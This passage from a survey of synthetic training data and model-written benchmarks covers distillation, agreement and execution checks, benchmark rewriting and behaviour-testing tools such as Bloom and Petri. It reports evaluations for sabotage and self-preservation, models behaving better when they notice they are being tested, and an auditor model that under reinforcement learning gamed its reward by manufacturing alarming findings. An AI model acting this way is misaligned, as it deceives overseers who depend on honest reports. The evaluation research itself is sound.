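The reasoning in training data also has to be complete. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a model that learned to operate websites from a teacher model's recorded sessions. It completed 41.5% of its test tasks after training on the teacher's full reasoning, 33.6% after training with the reasoning removed, and 31.0% after training with each piece of reasoning cut off at 500 characters.

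Researchers disagree about whether student models learn to reason like their teachers. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explore and verify more than their base models, as their teachers do, and also overthink more. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found little structural similarity between DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it. The two studies measure similarity differently, so both could be right. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a more practical test, checking whether the student can finish a correct solution from partway through. If it can't, that solution may be poor training data for that student, even if the teacher is strong.

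AI companies evidently think that a model's outputs can transfer its abilities to another model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities over more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic also described distillation itself as "widely used and legitimate", since labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

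### Checking by agreement

Much of the data that models generate now goes into reinforcement learning, which needs questions and a way to score answers but no example responses to copy. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A teacher model's clumsy answer therefore does no harm, but a wrong answer key makes training reward wrong attempts.

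*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adapted Self-Instruct to this kind of training. The generator, Qwen3-4B, gets two seed questions and reasons about them before it writes a new one of similar difficulty. It then solves its own question step by step to produce an answer key. The model also answers the question several times from scratch, and the pipeline discards the question if the most common answer differs from the key. Yu and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen3-4B on the remaining questions and measured its average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of hard science questions.

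| Training questions | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 36.1% |
| The seed questions themselves | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct, without reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning for the key only | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, with reasoning for question and key | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct after the agreement check | 2,926 | 57.2% |
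| CoT-Self-Instruct after the agreement check, larger set | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Working out the answer keys properly added 6.8 points, more than any later step. The agreement check added another 4.2 points, although it removed two-fifths of the questions. Agreement doesn't prove that a key is right, because the same model writes the key and casts the votes, and it can make the same mistake each time. The check also removes valid questions that the model usually gets wrong, which leaves the training set with a larger share of problems it can already solve.

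For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, Yu and colleagues used a reward model to score the quality of responses and kept the instruction whose worst response scored highest. Llama 3.1 8B trained on these instructions had an average win rate of 54.7% on two tests of instruction following, compared with 50.7% when trained on similarly filtered instructions from real users.

Other pipelines compare answers based on different sources. *S³-R1* (2026) uses one answer based on the correct documents and another based on keyword search results, and keeps a question only if the two answers overlap enough in wording.

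### Checking by execution

No vote is needed when a program can compute or test the answer. *SAT-RL* (2026) pairs each logic puzzle template with a program that computes the answer. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to check solutions. For each problem the solver model can't yet solve, a second model writes a related but easier one.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the older recipes to writing tasks for agents that work at the command line. The generator writes each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and a task is kept only if its solution passes the tests. Each recipe needed about 200 candidates to yield 100 working tasks. A pass shows that the solution and the tests agree, but the same generator wrote both and could have misinterpreted the instruction the same way in each.

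Wu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 100 tasks from each recipe. Before this training, the model solved 40.0% of one command-line benchmark. Self-Instruct tasks raised that to 45.6% and Evol-Instruct tasks to 46.8%, but on a second benchmark Self-Instruct scored higher, with 27.3% against 25.6%. Their own recipe did best on both, with 49.2% and 29.4%. Their recipe first measures how often the model solves each seed task, then makes the task harder, easier or just different, aiming for a success rate of about half. *SynCo* (2026) also adapts to the student, by including the student's recent weaknesses and the generator's rejected tasks in the prompt for each new problem.

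*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia combined several of these ideas for its Nemotron 3.5 models. Nvidia reused the mathematics and science problems from an earlier model and had a newer teacher model, Kimi K3, write new solutions. For finance, a teacher model wrote analyst-style questions from companies' regulatory filings, and Nvidia used repeated sampling and voting to check that the questions had good answers. A second track varied the company, reporting period and type of filing to fill gaps in coverage, much as Self-Align varied topics. Teacher models then solved the remaining questions again to measure their difficulty, which determined whether each question was used for fine-tuning on worked examples or for reinforcement learning.

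Tasks that people write are still useful for training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes further training of the larger Nemotron model on expert-built tasks. One set contained only single requests, but training on it raised the model's score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, by 8.3 points.

Some generated training questions now have the same form as test items. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Nvidia dataset for which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models expanded mathematics and science seeds, over several rounds, into multiple-choice questions with worked solutions. The dataset also contains general questions in the style of MMLU. *Hermes* (2026) used one pipeline to generate both training and test problems. The pipeline produced 1,141 mathematics problems from 903 seeds, of which 708 passed a solvability check and 500 went into training. The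 same pipeline produced a benchmark from problems set in two American mathematics competitions.

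## How are existing benchmark questions turned into new ones?

Researchers rewrite benchmark questions much as Self-Instruct generates training data, but they use the new questions to test models rather than train them.

| Step | Writing training data | Rewriting a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human-written seed tasks | Existing benchmark items |
| Generation | A model writes new instructions | A model writes variants of the items |
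| Answers | Responses for a model to learn from | Answer keys for scoring models |
| Filter | Rejects instructions too similar to the pool | Rejects faulty variants and, in some methods, variants that add nothing new |
| Use | Fine-tuning a model | Scoring models, whose parameters stay the same |

Wrong answers do much more harm in a test than in training data. GPT-3 improved when it was trained on its own faulty outputs, but a test with a wrong answer key marks correct answers wrong and gives credit to any model that makes the same mistake as the generator. Most of the work in rewriting methods therefore goes into checking the answer keys.

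Self-Instruct's similarity filter also works poorly for rewriting existing questions. If someone swapped "seller" and "buyers" in the monopoly item to get one buyer and many sellers, the filter would reject the new question as too similar, even though its answer is different. Most rewriting methods rely on a model's judgement instead, and some don't check for novelty.

### Rewriting one question

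The monopoly item shows what the common operations do. Its original options are monopsony, monopoly, oligopoly and perfect competition.

| Operation | New version | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which term describes a market where a single firm supplies a large number of customers?" | monopoly |
| Irrelevant detail | "A market for bottled water, which grew by 4% last year, has one seller and many buyers. What is it called?" | monopoly |
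| Changed detail | "A market has one buyer and many sellers. What is it called?" | monopsony |
| Added reasoning step | "A market has four sellers and many buyers. One of the sellers takes over the other three. What is the market called now?" | monopoly |
| More options | The original question, with duopoly, duopsony, oligopsony, bilateral monopoly, monopolistic competition and natural monopoly as further options | monopoly |

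Paraphrasing a question or adding an irrelevant detail leaves the original answer correct, as long as the meaning stays the same. Changing a relevant detail requires a new answer key. It also catches a model that has memorized the original question and overlooks the change, because "monopoly" is still among the options but is now wrong. In the version with the takeover, anyone who stops after the first sentence may wrongly choose "oligopoly".

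Adding options can introduce errors, even though it seems the safest operation. One of the six new options is "natural monopoly," which also has one seller and many buyers, so a student could defend that answer.

### Rewrites that need a new key

Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, had GPT-4 do every part of the work, from choosing the items to checking the results. The process has four steps:

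1. **Pre-filter.** GPT-4 answers the original item, and the item stays only if the answer matches the key.
2. **Creator.** GPT-4 sees the item with its key and rewrites it. If the rewrite changes the answer, GPT-4 reasons step by step to a new key.
3. **Wrong-option writer.** GPT-4 alters the new key to produce an incorrect answer.
4. **Verifier.** GPT-4 judges whether the new key answers the question, and separately whether the wrong option does. The variant enters the test only if the verdicts are yes for the key and no for the wrong option.

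Adding a wrong option protects against a verifier that approves everything. It also turns questions with long, free-form answers into two-option questions that are easy to score.

The creator uses six operations. The published examples all start from a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18 a day.

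- An alternative question asks what she earns in a week if she also uses two eggs a day for an omelette ($98).
- A more complex question asks how many days she needs to save $100 (six).
- A paraphrase gives the same facts in other words ($18).
- Added noise mentions cows that produce four litres of milk a day ($18).
- Changed details give her 20 eggs, five for breakfast and a price of $2.50 ($27.50).
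- A sub-ability question asks about part of the solution, such as which steps it needs (find the number of eggs sold, then the money).

The team took 100 items from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, CLUTRR (puzzles about family relationships), and two sets of yes-or-no questions, StrategyQA and BoolQ. The pre-filter kept 96 of the GSM8K items, and the verification step then rejected about a quarter of the variants made from them. It rejected only 6% of the paraphrases and of the items with added noise, but 43% of the more complex questions and 36% of those with changed details. GPT-4 was evidently much worse at producing sound items when the answer had to change.

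The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the models of that time, leaving out the sub-ability questions.

| Model | Original items | All variants | Alternative and more complex questions | Altered contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 93.1% | 85.0% | 97.1% |
| ChatGPT | 92.0% | 73.1% | 60.8% | 79.3% |
| ChatGLM | 67.0% | 56.0% | 42.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 59.0% | 54.0% | 40.8% | 60.6% |
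| Mistral 7B | 40.2% | 32.7% | 27.5% | 35.3% |

GPT-4 scored 100% on the original items because the pre-filter kept only items it had just answered correctly, so its score could only stay the same or go down. Before filtering, it had answered 96 of the 100 sampled items correctly, some of them perhaps by luck. It might well have scored about 96% again on new questions no harder than the old ones, so up to four of the seven points it lost may be a selection effect.

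The verifier, by contrast, biases GPT-4's score upward, since it removes variants whose answer keys GPT-4 doesn't accept. GPT-4 still missed 25 of the 361 remaining variants, although it had written and approved all their keys. Wang, Long and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 having the original problem and its correct answer in view when it wrote the variants, which made the reasoning easier. Some of the keys may also be wrong.

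ChatGPT's 19-point fall is more informative, because the pre-filter did not select items by ChatGPT's own answers. Most of the fall came from the alternative and more complex questions, on which ChatGPT lost over 32 points. Across the four benchmarks, paraphrases and added noise had little effect on any model. So the method mostly made the questions harder, and the lower scores are weak evidence of whether models had depended on the original wording. Some tests did not become harder. ChatGPT's score on BoolQ rose by a point, and Llama 2's score on CLUTRR rose from 34.8% to 41.1%.

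ChatGLM trailed ChatGPT on the original items but beat it on the questions for all three sub-abilities. This result was misleading, because part of ChatGPT's poor performance came from the two-option format. The team found that ChatGPT tended to choose option A whatever the question.

To check the answer keys, the team examined 115 variants that ChatGPT had got wrong and judged 110 of them accurate. Wrong keys are most likely to be found among such variants, so the error rate in the whole set is probably lower than the 4% in this sample.

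### Rewrites that keep the old key

In *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed existing questions only in ways that should keep the right answer the same, because they couldn't guarantee that a completely new problem would be correct. GPT-4-Turbo reworded the question and the options, added background that didn't help answer the question, and added a plausible but wrong fifth option. Ordinary code shuffled the options.

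A second GPT-4-Turbo prompt compares each rewritten item with the original and outputs yes or no. If the output is no, the rewriter produces another version. A researcher can generate a new set of variants for every evaluation. Zhu and colleagues ran their evaluation three times, and the MMLU scores varied little between runs.

| Change to the MMLU items | GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
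| Options shuffled | 83.7% |
| Unhelpful background added | 81.5% |
| Fifth option added | 81.4% |
| Options reworded | 80.3% |
| Question reworded | 78.4% |
| All five changes | 68.9% |

The individual losses add up to about 17 points, close to the 15.5 points GPT-4-Turbo lost with all five changes together. Five other models also lost points on MMLU, from 4 for Yi-34B to 12 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Rewording the question surprisingly did the most damage, even though a faithful paraphrase should change the least. One published example suggests why. The original MMLU item quotes Edward Gibbon on religion in the Roman Empire and asks for a summary of his view. The rewritten item names Gibbon's book and asks how he described the attitudes of the public, philosophers and officials, but it leaves out the quotation. It therefore tests knowledge of what Gibbon wrote instead of reading comprehension.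 The judge is prompted to check only whether both versions assess "the same concept or knowledge area", which they arguably do.

Zhu and colleagues also had 30 people with university degrees examine 1,800 rewritten items. These reviewers judged 94% equivalent to the originals and found the answer key still correct in 97%. But the researchers checked the language, background and extra-option changes in separate samples. An item that has undergone all five changes is more likely to contain an error, so wrong answer keys probably explain a few points of the 15.5-point fall.

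A reworded question that keeps the original answer key also keeps any mistake in it. One GSM8K problem concerns a hurdler who takes 40 seconds and then improves his speed by 10%. The key gives 36 seconds, which takes 10% off the time, but the correct answer is 36.36. A test made by rewording MMLU likewise inherits MMLU's faulty questions unless someone corrects them first.

The method needed the best model available at the time for both rewriting and judging. When GPT-3.5-Turbo or Gemini Pro was the judge, it accepted questions whose meaning had changed. When either model did the rewriting, it often changed the question's meaning, and GPT-4-Turbo didn't reliably catch these changes.

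Zhu and colleagues then used their test generator to make training data. They applied it to the training portions of MMLU and of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the output. The model's accuracy rose by about 2% on average. The training data also included the original questions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

### Adding wrong options

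Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with more human checking. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new answer options for the MMLU questions but did not change the questions.

The team first removed easy questions. It tested eight small models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, on 13,937 MMLU questions and dropped every question that more than four models answered correctly. This removed 5,886 questions (42%), including 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions.

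To replace them, the team collected problems from a website of science and engineering exercises and from two existing datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench. Many of these came with worked solutions or short answers instead of answer options. GPT-4-Turbo extracted an answer from each solution and wrote three wrong options. People compared the extracted answers with the solutions.

GPT-4-Turbo then expanded the questions from four answer options to ten. Its prompt contained one example question, about the structure of the United Nations Security Council, whose added options recombine the numbers of permanent and rotating members with different veto rights.

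Experts reviewed the result in two phases. They first checked the answer keys and discarded questions that needed an image, lacked information or didn't suit a multiple-choice format. Gemini 1.5 Pro then looked for options marked as wrong that might also be correct, and experts reviewed those.

| Fault found | Questions from MMLU | Questions from the exercise website |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 350 | 483 |
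| Option treated as wrong but actually correct | 1,953 | 293 |
| Unusable question | 385 | 862 |

By far the most common fault in the items from MMLU was an option marked wrong that was actually correct. The team says this arose mainly from the options GPT-4-Turbo had written. The experts deleted these options, so 17% of the finished questions have fewer than ten. The final benchmark has 12,032 questions, 57% of them from MMLU, with 9.47 options on average. Random guessing now scores a little over 10%, down from 25%.

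The next table gives scores from 2024, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

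With reasoning, GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 2 points on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o on MMLU but raised its MMLU-Pro score by 19 points. MMLU-Pro scores also depended less on the wording of the prompt, typically varying by about 2 points across 24 reasonable prompts, less than half as much as on MMLU.

Only some of these gains come from the extra options. The team also removed the easy questions and took 43% of the final set from other sources, including many calculation problems. Gemma 7B's fall is also partly a selection effect, because it was one of the eight models whose correct answers decided which questions to drop. This filter made the small models' final scores lower than a neutral choice of questions would have, while the pre-filter in Benchmark Self-Evolving made GPT-4's starting score too high.

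Researchers can add still more answer options whenever a test becomes too easy. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU-Robust, which adds plausible options to MMLU-Pro's ten over several rounds. It is designed to track how a model's internal activity changes as the questions become less like those in its training data.

### Rewriting programming problems

Programming problems have an advantage over multiple-choice items because a computer can run the answer. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 problems, gives a model the description of a function and runs the model's code on test inputs. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn these problems into 828 new ones, called EvoEval.

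One original problem asks for a function that counts the vowels in a piece of text. GPT-4 changed it in five ways:

- Difficult: the caller can also supply a custom list of vowels.
- Creative: the function invents an alias, using vowels and consonants in an unusual story.
- Subtle: only lowercase vowels count.
- Combine: a second problem, about planets, joins the first, and the function returns the vowels in each planet's name in order of orbit.
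- Tool use: the problem supplies a ready-made function that checks whether a letter is a vowel.

Each of these sets has 100 problems. Two more sets reword all 164 original descriptions without changing the tasks, one making them longer and the other shorter. The prompt for difficult problems closely resembles Evol-Instruct's prompts.

For the problems whose task changed, GPT-4 writes a solution and a set of test inputs, and running the solution on the inputs gives the expected outputs. GPT-4 adds some of these input-output pairs to the description as examples and writes a second solution from the revised text. If the two solutions give different outputs, GPT-4 rewrites the description and the process repeats. As with the agreement check in CoT-Self-Instruct, the two solutions can agree because they share a misreading. Xia and colleagues therefore checked every problem and solution by hand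 and corrected them where necessary before generating more tests.

The paper reported that performance fell by an average of 39.4% in relative terms across 51 models and the five sets of changed tasks. The fall was 78.1% for combined problems, 58.7% for difficult ones and 50.2% for creative ones, but only about 5% for the other two sets. The small fall for subtle changes is misleading because it compares 100 new problems with all 164 originals, and the 100 originals that GPT-4 changed were easier than the rest. Performance on the subtly changed problems was 24.0% lower than on those 100 originals.

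Combining two problems can produce one that is harder than either original. GPT-4 could solve both original problems in 93 of the 100 pairs, but solved only 50 of the combinations made from those pairs.

Rankings changed too. GPT-4 and Claude 3 tied on HumanEval at 82.3%, but GPT-4 did better on the new difficult and creative problems, and Claude 3 did better on the subtly changed ones.

WizardCoder-1.1 and Phind-CodeLlama-2 have similar HumanEval scores (73.8% and 70.7%), but on the difficult problems WizardCoder scored 48%, close to GPT-4's 52%, while Phind-CodeLlama-2 scored 22%. WizardCoder's training data was made by repeatedly rewriting programming tasks to make them more complex, and Xia and colleagues suggest that this partly explains its lead. If so, a model can score higher on a rewritten test because its developers used similar rewriting prompts for its training data, even if it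 has never seen the test problems.

### Recorded runs instead of a model's opinion

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended rewriting to tests of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. The answer to such a task may depend on a chain of searches and calculations, so a model's judgment that the answer key is right is less reliable than it is for a school mathematics problem. However, a program can rerun an agent's recorded steps.

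Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used such records in TRACE, a system described in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*. They started from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants on which the best agents had scored above 90%.

One example starts with the question of what Taylor Swift's first album is called. A proposer model looks for ways to make the question harder, for instance by moving from the album to the music video for one of its songs. An executor model then searches with real tools. It identifies the actor in the video, finds a television series he appeared in, and looks into his own music career. After the search, it writes the new question, which asks for the title of the actor's first studio album without naming him, Swift's album or the song.

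The executor finds an answer first and then writes a question to fit it, much as instruction backtranslation produces training data.

A validator then repeats every recorded tool call and compares the result with the record. It also checks the reasoning as a whole, including whether the question has a single answer. Finally, a separate model attempts the task without seeing the recorded solution, and TRACE rejects the task if that model solves it reliably.

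| Model | GAIA | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |

Part of this drop comes from the last check, which removed 42 tasks in each round for being too easy. The sets are also small. The percentages are consistent with about 70 tasks per round, so a single task changes a score by more than a percentage point. After two rounds, the four models' scores are too close to rank them.

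TRACE also rewrote problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 90.3% after two rounds and 71.7% after four. Its average solution grew by about 8,000 tokens over the four rounds, which suggests the problems took more work to solve and weren't just badly worded.

Repeating the tool calls replaces a model's opinion with evidence in only part of the check. A model still decides whether the repeated output supports the recorded one, because the validator is prompted to look for consistent information rather than identical text. Models also judge whether the question leads to just one answer. Guo and colleagues did not have people review every finished task, and they acknowledge that subtle flaws may remain.

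Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, went further by rewriting the checking program together with the task. Their system, CUA-SEE, starts from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software such as Chrome and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. OSWorld's programs check the results of its existing tasks, so a new task needs a new program.

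GPT-5.5 writes both. It splits the task into requirements and writes a check for each, keeping, changing or removing checks from the earlier version as needed. The checks read the software's state, such as the contents of a spreadsheet cell. A second agent, working separately from the one that writes the checks, produces a correctly finished version of the task. The checking program must fail the untouched starting state and pass the finished one.

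CUA-SEE also has an explicit novelty check, which many rewriting methods lack. A shared register lists the software operations that the tests already cover. A new task must add an operation or be measurably harder, and moving the same task to a different program doesn't count.

The team rewrote 100 OSWorld tasks over four rounds and ran five agents on every version. The figures below are averages over the agents, except for the last column.

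| Version | Score out of 100 | Tasks fully solved | Steps per task | Software operations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OSWorld | 77.6 | 77.6% | 19.5 | 127 |
| Round 1 | 60.6 | 35.8% | 27.4 | 235 |
| Round 2 | 59.7 | 31.8% | 32.7 | 311 |
| Round 3 | 54.0 | 23.0% | 37.4 | 391 |
| Round 4 | 47.5 | 16.4% | 39.3 | 464 |

The original tasks are scored differently, with no partial credit in these results, so the score column is only comparable from round 1 onwards. Some of the later decline may also come from the limit of 50 steps per task. Qwen 3.7 Plus averaged 47 steps in round 4, so it must often have reached the limit.

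The harder tasks didn't separate the agents better overall. The best and worst scores were 21 points apart on the original tasks and less than 10 points apart in round 4, although larger differences remained within individual programs. GPT-5.5 scored lowest of the five on both versions, even though it had written the new tasks.

CUA-SEE can also write a separate series of tasks for each agent, making them harder after a success and easier after a failure, to find where the agent starts to fail. These tests show an agent's weaknesses, but researchers can't compare scores across agents because each agent gets different tasks.

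Human reviewers agreed with the checking programs on 84.0% of 400 runs by one agent, Kimi K2.6, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. Most of the disagreements the team examined happened because the checks couldn't read part of the software's state or didn't cover every requirement. An executable check always scores the same result the same way, but it can still pass a task the agent only partly finished.

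## How do models write whole new tests from a description or a source text?

Rewriting requires an existing benchmark, and for many purposes there is none. A hospital may want to know which model best answers questions about its own treatment guidelines, and a developer may want to know how often its model flatters users. In these cases, the generator starts from a description of what to test or from documents that contain the answers.

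### Tests of behaviour

Some tests measure what a model tends to do instead of what it knows, and these rarely have an answer key. For example, finding out how often a model goes along with a user's delusions requires holding many realistic conversations with it and then reading them, and models can now do both.

Anthropic released two tools for this in late 2025. One of them, Bloom, measures a single behaviour in depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

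1. **Understanding.** A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, plus any example conversations, and writes an account of how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Each has a setting, a simulated user and a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation starts.
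3. **Rollout.** A model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. It stops at a turn limit or once the behaviour appears.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared.

The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours: going along with delusions, carrying out sabotage over a long task when told to, preserving themselves, and favouring themselves in a decision. They ran three sets of 100 conversations per model for each behaviour. The team planned, refined and generated all four tests in only a few days.

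Bloom writes new conversations on every run, so a score is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it. Researchers who need to ask every model identical questions can fix the wording, but only for tests with a single exchange.

Nobody knows how often a model really shows a behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom on models whose behaviour they had set themselves. They used system prompts to give ten copies of Claude models one odd trait each, hid those prompts from the models running the test, and compared each copy with its unaltered original. Bloom distinguished the copy from the original for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the original showed about as often as the altered copy. This check is somewhat lenient, because a trait set by a system prompt is probably easier to detect than one that emerges in training.

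The team also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and agreed with them best at the two ends of the scale. It had an advantage because the team had refined the judging prompts using mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of test writer can greatly affect the results. One altered copy of a model scored about 6 points higher than its original on the ten-point scale when most models acted out the scenarios, but the gap was 1 point when GPT-5 did. In another experiment, several models wrote questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. An elicitation rate therefore depends on both the tested model and the test writer, so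 it is safest to compare only models that faced the same writer.

Anthropic's other tool, Petri, explores many behaviours at once. It needs more human input, because people write short instructions for each scenario, which an auditor model develops into a conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a library of 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new. The scores allow comparisons between models but mean little as absolute rates, because they depend on how many of the seeds give a model the chance to misbehave.

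Capable models often notice that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. To make its tests harder to recognize, Anthropic rewrote its seeds with more concrete detail and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. They also weakened the test a little, because some opportunities to misbehave now appeared late in the conversation amid mundane material, and some models missed them.

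In 2026 Anthropic connected Petri with Bloom and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Anthropic also released an add-on that runs the tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

The auditor can also be trained for the job, though a badly chosen reward teaches it to write misleading tests. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded Claude Haiku 4.5 for each investigation separately. They tried two versions of this reward, one of which scored how concerning the results looked. In both, Haiku learned to cheat, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included some models with nothing to find. After this training, Haiku's investigations scored 72.7 for quality, against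 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, with few false alarms.

### BenchMaker

Tests of knowledge and reasoning need answer keys, and a model that has only a description must supply them from memory. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) first tried simply asking a model for such a test. They gave GPT-4o mini short descriptions of three kinds of test, matching MATH, MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions. The questions suited the descriptions well, but their wording was repetitive, many answer keys were wrong, and the requested difficulty levels had almost no relation to how hard the questions were.

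The method they built to fix this, BenchMaker, uses the same model throughout:

1. From the description, the model draws up a list of attributes with possible values, and a list of strategies for making questions easier or harder.
2. For each new item it receives a random selection of attributes. For an economics test these might be "topic: market structure" and "setting: farming".
3. It writes the question, the reasoning, the options and the key in turn, and checks its work after each step. If it finds an error, it starts again.
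4. It produces five candidates this way, and the program keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples in the prompt.
5. The model then takes its own test, answering the question several times without the key.
6. If the most common answer differs from the key, the model compares the two lines of reasoning side by side and decides which is right.

Suppose BenchMaker had written the GSM8K problem about the hurdler, with its wrong key of 36 seconds, and most new attempts had given 36.36. The model would see both solutions and could correct the key. Yuan and colleagues had the model compare solutions because models are poor at judging their own earlier answers to hard questions, and better at choosing between two answers. The comparison also keeps the disputed question, which the agreement check in CoT-Self-Instruct would discard.

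Step 5 also measures difficulty:

difficulty = (attempts that disagree with the key) ÷ (all attempts)

If three out of ten attempts don't match the answer key, the difficulty is 0.3. To test this measure, Yuan and colleagues treated the average error rate of 12 other models on each item as that item's actual difficulty. They compared the two difficulty scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

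| Source of the difficulty estimate (MMLU-Pro task) | Correlation with actual difficulty |
|---|---|
| The level requested in the prompt | 0.021 |
| The model's own rating of the finished item | 0.089 |
| The model's failure rate on the item | 0.415 |

A model asked for a hard economics question apparently writes one that sounds advanced but may be easy. Failure rate is a better guide to difficulty, though a correlation of 0.415 is modest.

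BenchMaker also uses the estimate to make the test harder. It puts the most difficult items so far into the prompt, along with strategies from its list for raising difficulty, and asks for a harder one. Evol-Instruct has no comparable measurement of whether a rewrite made an instruction harder.

In the conference version, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) added the parts one by one on the MATH task and tested the results on 21 models. Key correctness in the table is a judge model's score, scaled so that MATH gets 1. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on the generated test and on MATH, which is 1 when the two sets lie on a straight line.

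| Version | Key correctness | Difficulty estimate against actual difficulty | Error rate on the hardest items | Correlation with MATH scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.69 | 0.12 | 57.0% | 0.65 |
| + attributes and choice among candidates | 0.66 | 0.17 | 54.8% | 0.78 |
| + a check after each step | 0.93 | 0.17 | 48.1% | 0.79 |
| + comparison of conflicting answers | 0.99 | 0.20 | 43.4% | 0.85 |
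| + failure rate as the difficulty estimate | 0.99 | 0.42 | 43.4% | 0.85 |
| + hardest items as examples | 0.97 | 0.47 | 60.1% | 0.90 |
| + difficulty strategies (complete BenchMaker) | 0.92 | 0.45 | 65.0% | 0.93 |

As the answer keys improved, the hardest items seemed to become easier, with the error rate falling from 54.8% to 43.4%, probably because the models had been marked wrong for correct answers. In the last two rows, the items get harder and the keys get worse. Harder questions are more likely to be given a wrong key. But a wrong key also produces a high failure rate, so choosing the items with the highest failure rates as examples will favour some that are faulty rather than hard.

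The attributes gave the questions a richer vocabulary, but two questions were no more likely than before to be missed by different models. More varied wording evidently doesn't guarantee more variety in what the questions test.

The key-correctness scores also need care because a model produced them. When Yuan and colleagues had a judge model rate the human-written MATH items, it gave lower marks to harder ones. It wrote longer analyses for harder items, which gave it more chances to make mistakes, so the team estimated the effect of length statistically and removed it. They also read 80 generated items themselves and found six (7.5%) faulty, three of them with wrong keys. The judge flagged five items, only three of which were among the six.

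On the MMLU-Pro task, the 12 models' scores on the generated test had a Pearson correlation of 0.967 with their scores on the real one. Each item cost half a cent and took 0.38 minutes. The whole test, with 500 items for each of 13 subjects, cost roughly $33. GPT-4o, a stronger generator, cost about 17 times as much per item and did only slightly better on the MATH task (0.941 against 0.935).

Plain prompting reached a correlation of 0.850 on the MMLU-Pro task even though its difficulty levels were close to random, so a high correlation with an existing benchmark is easier to get than it sounds. The 2026 version, with 21 models, reports a correlation of 0.969 for BenchMaker, almost the same as in the earlier version, but only 0.898 for a smaller test with 125 items per subject.

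### Why a source text helps

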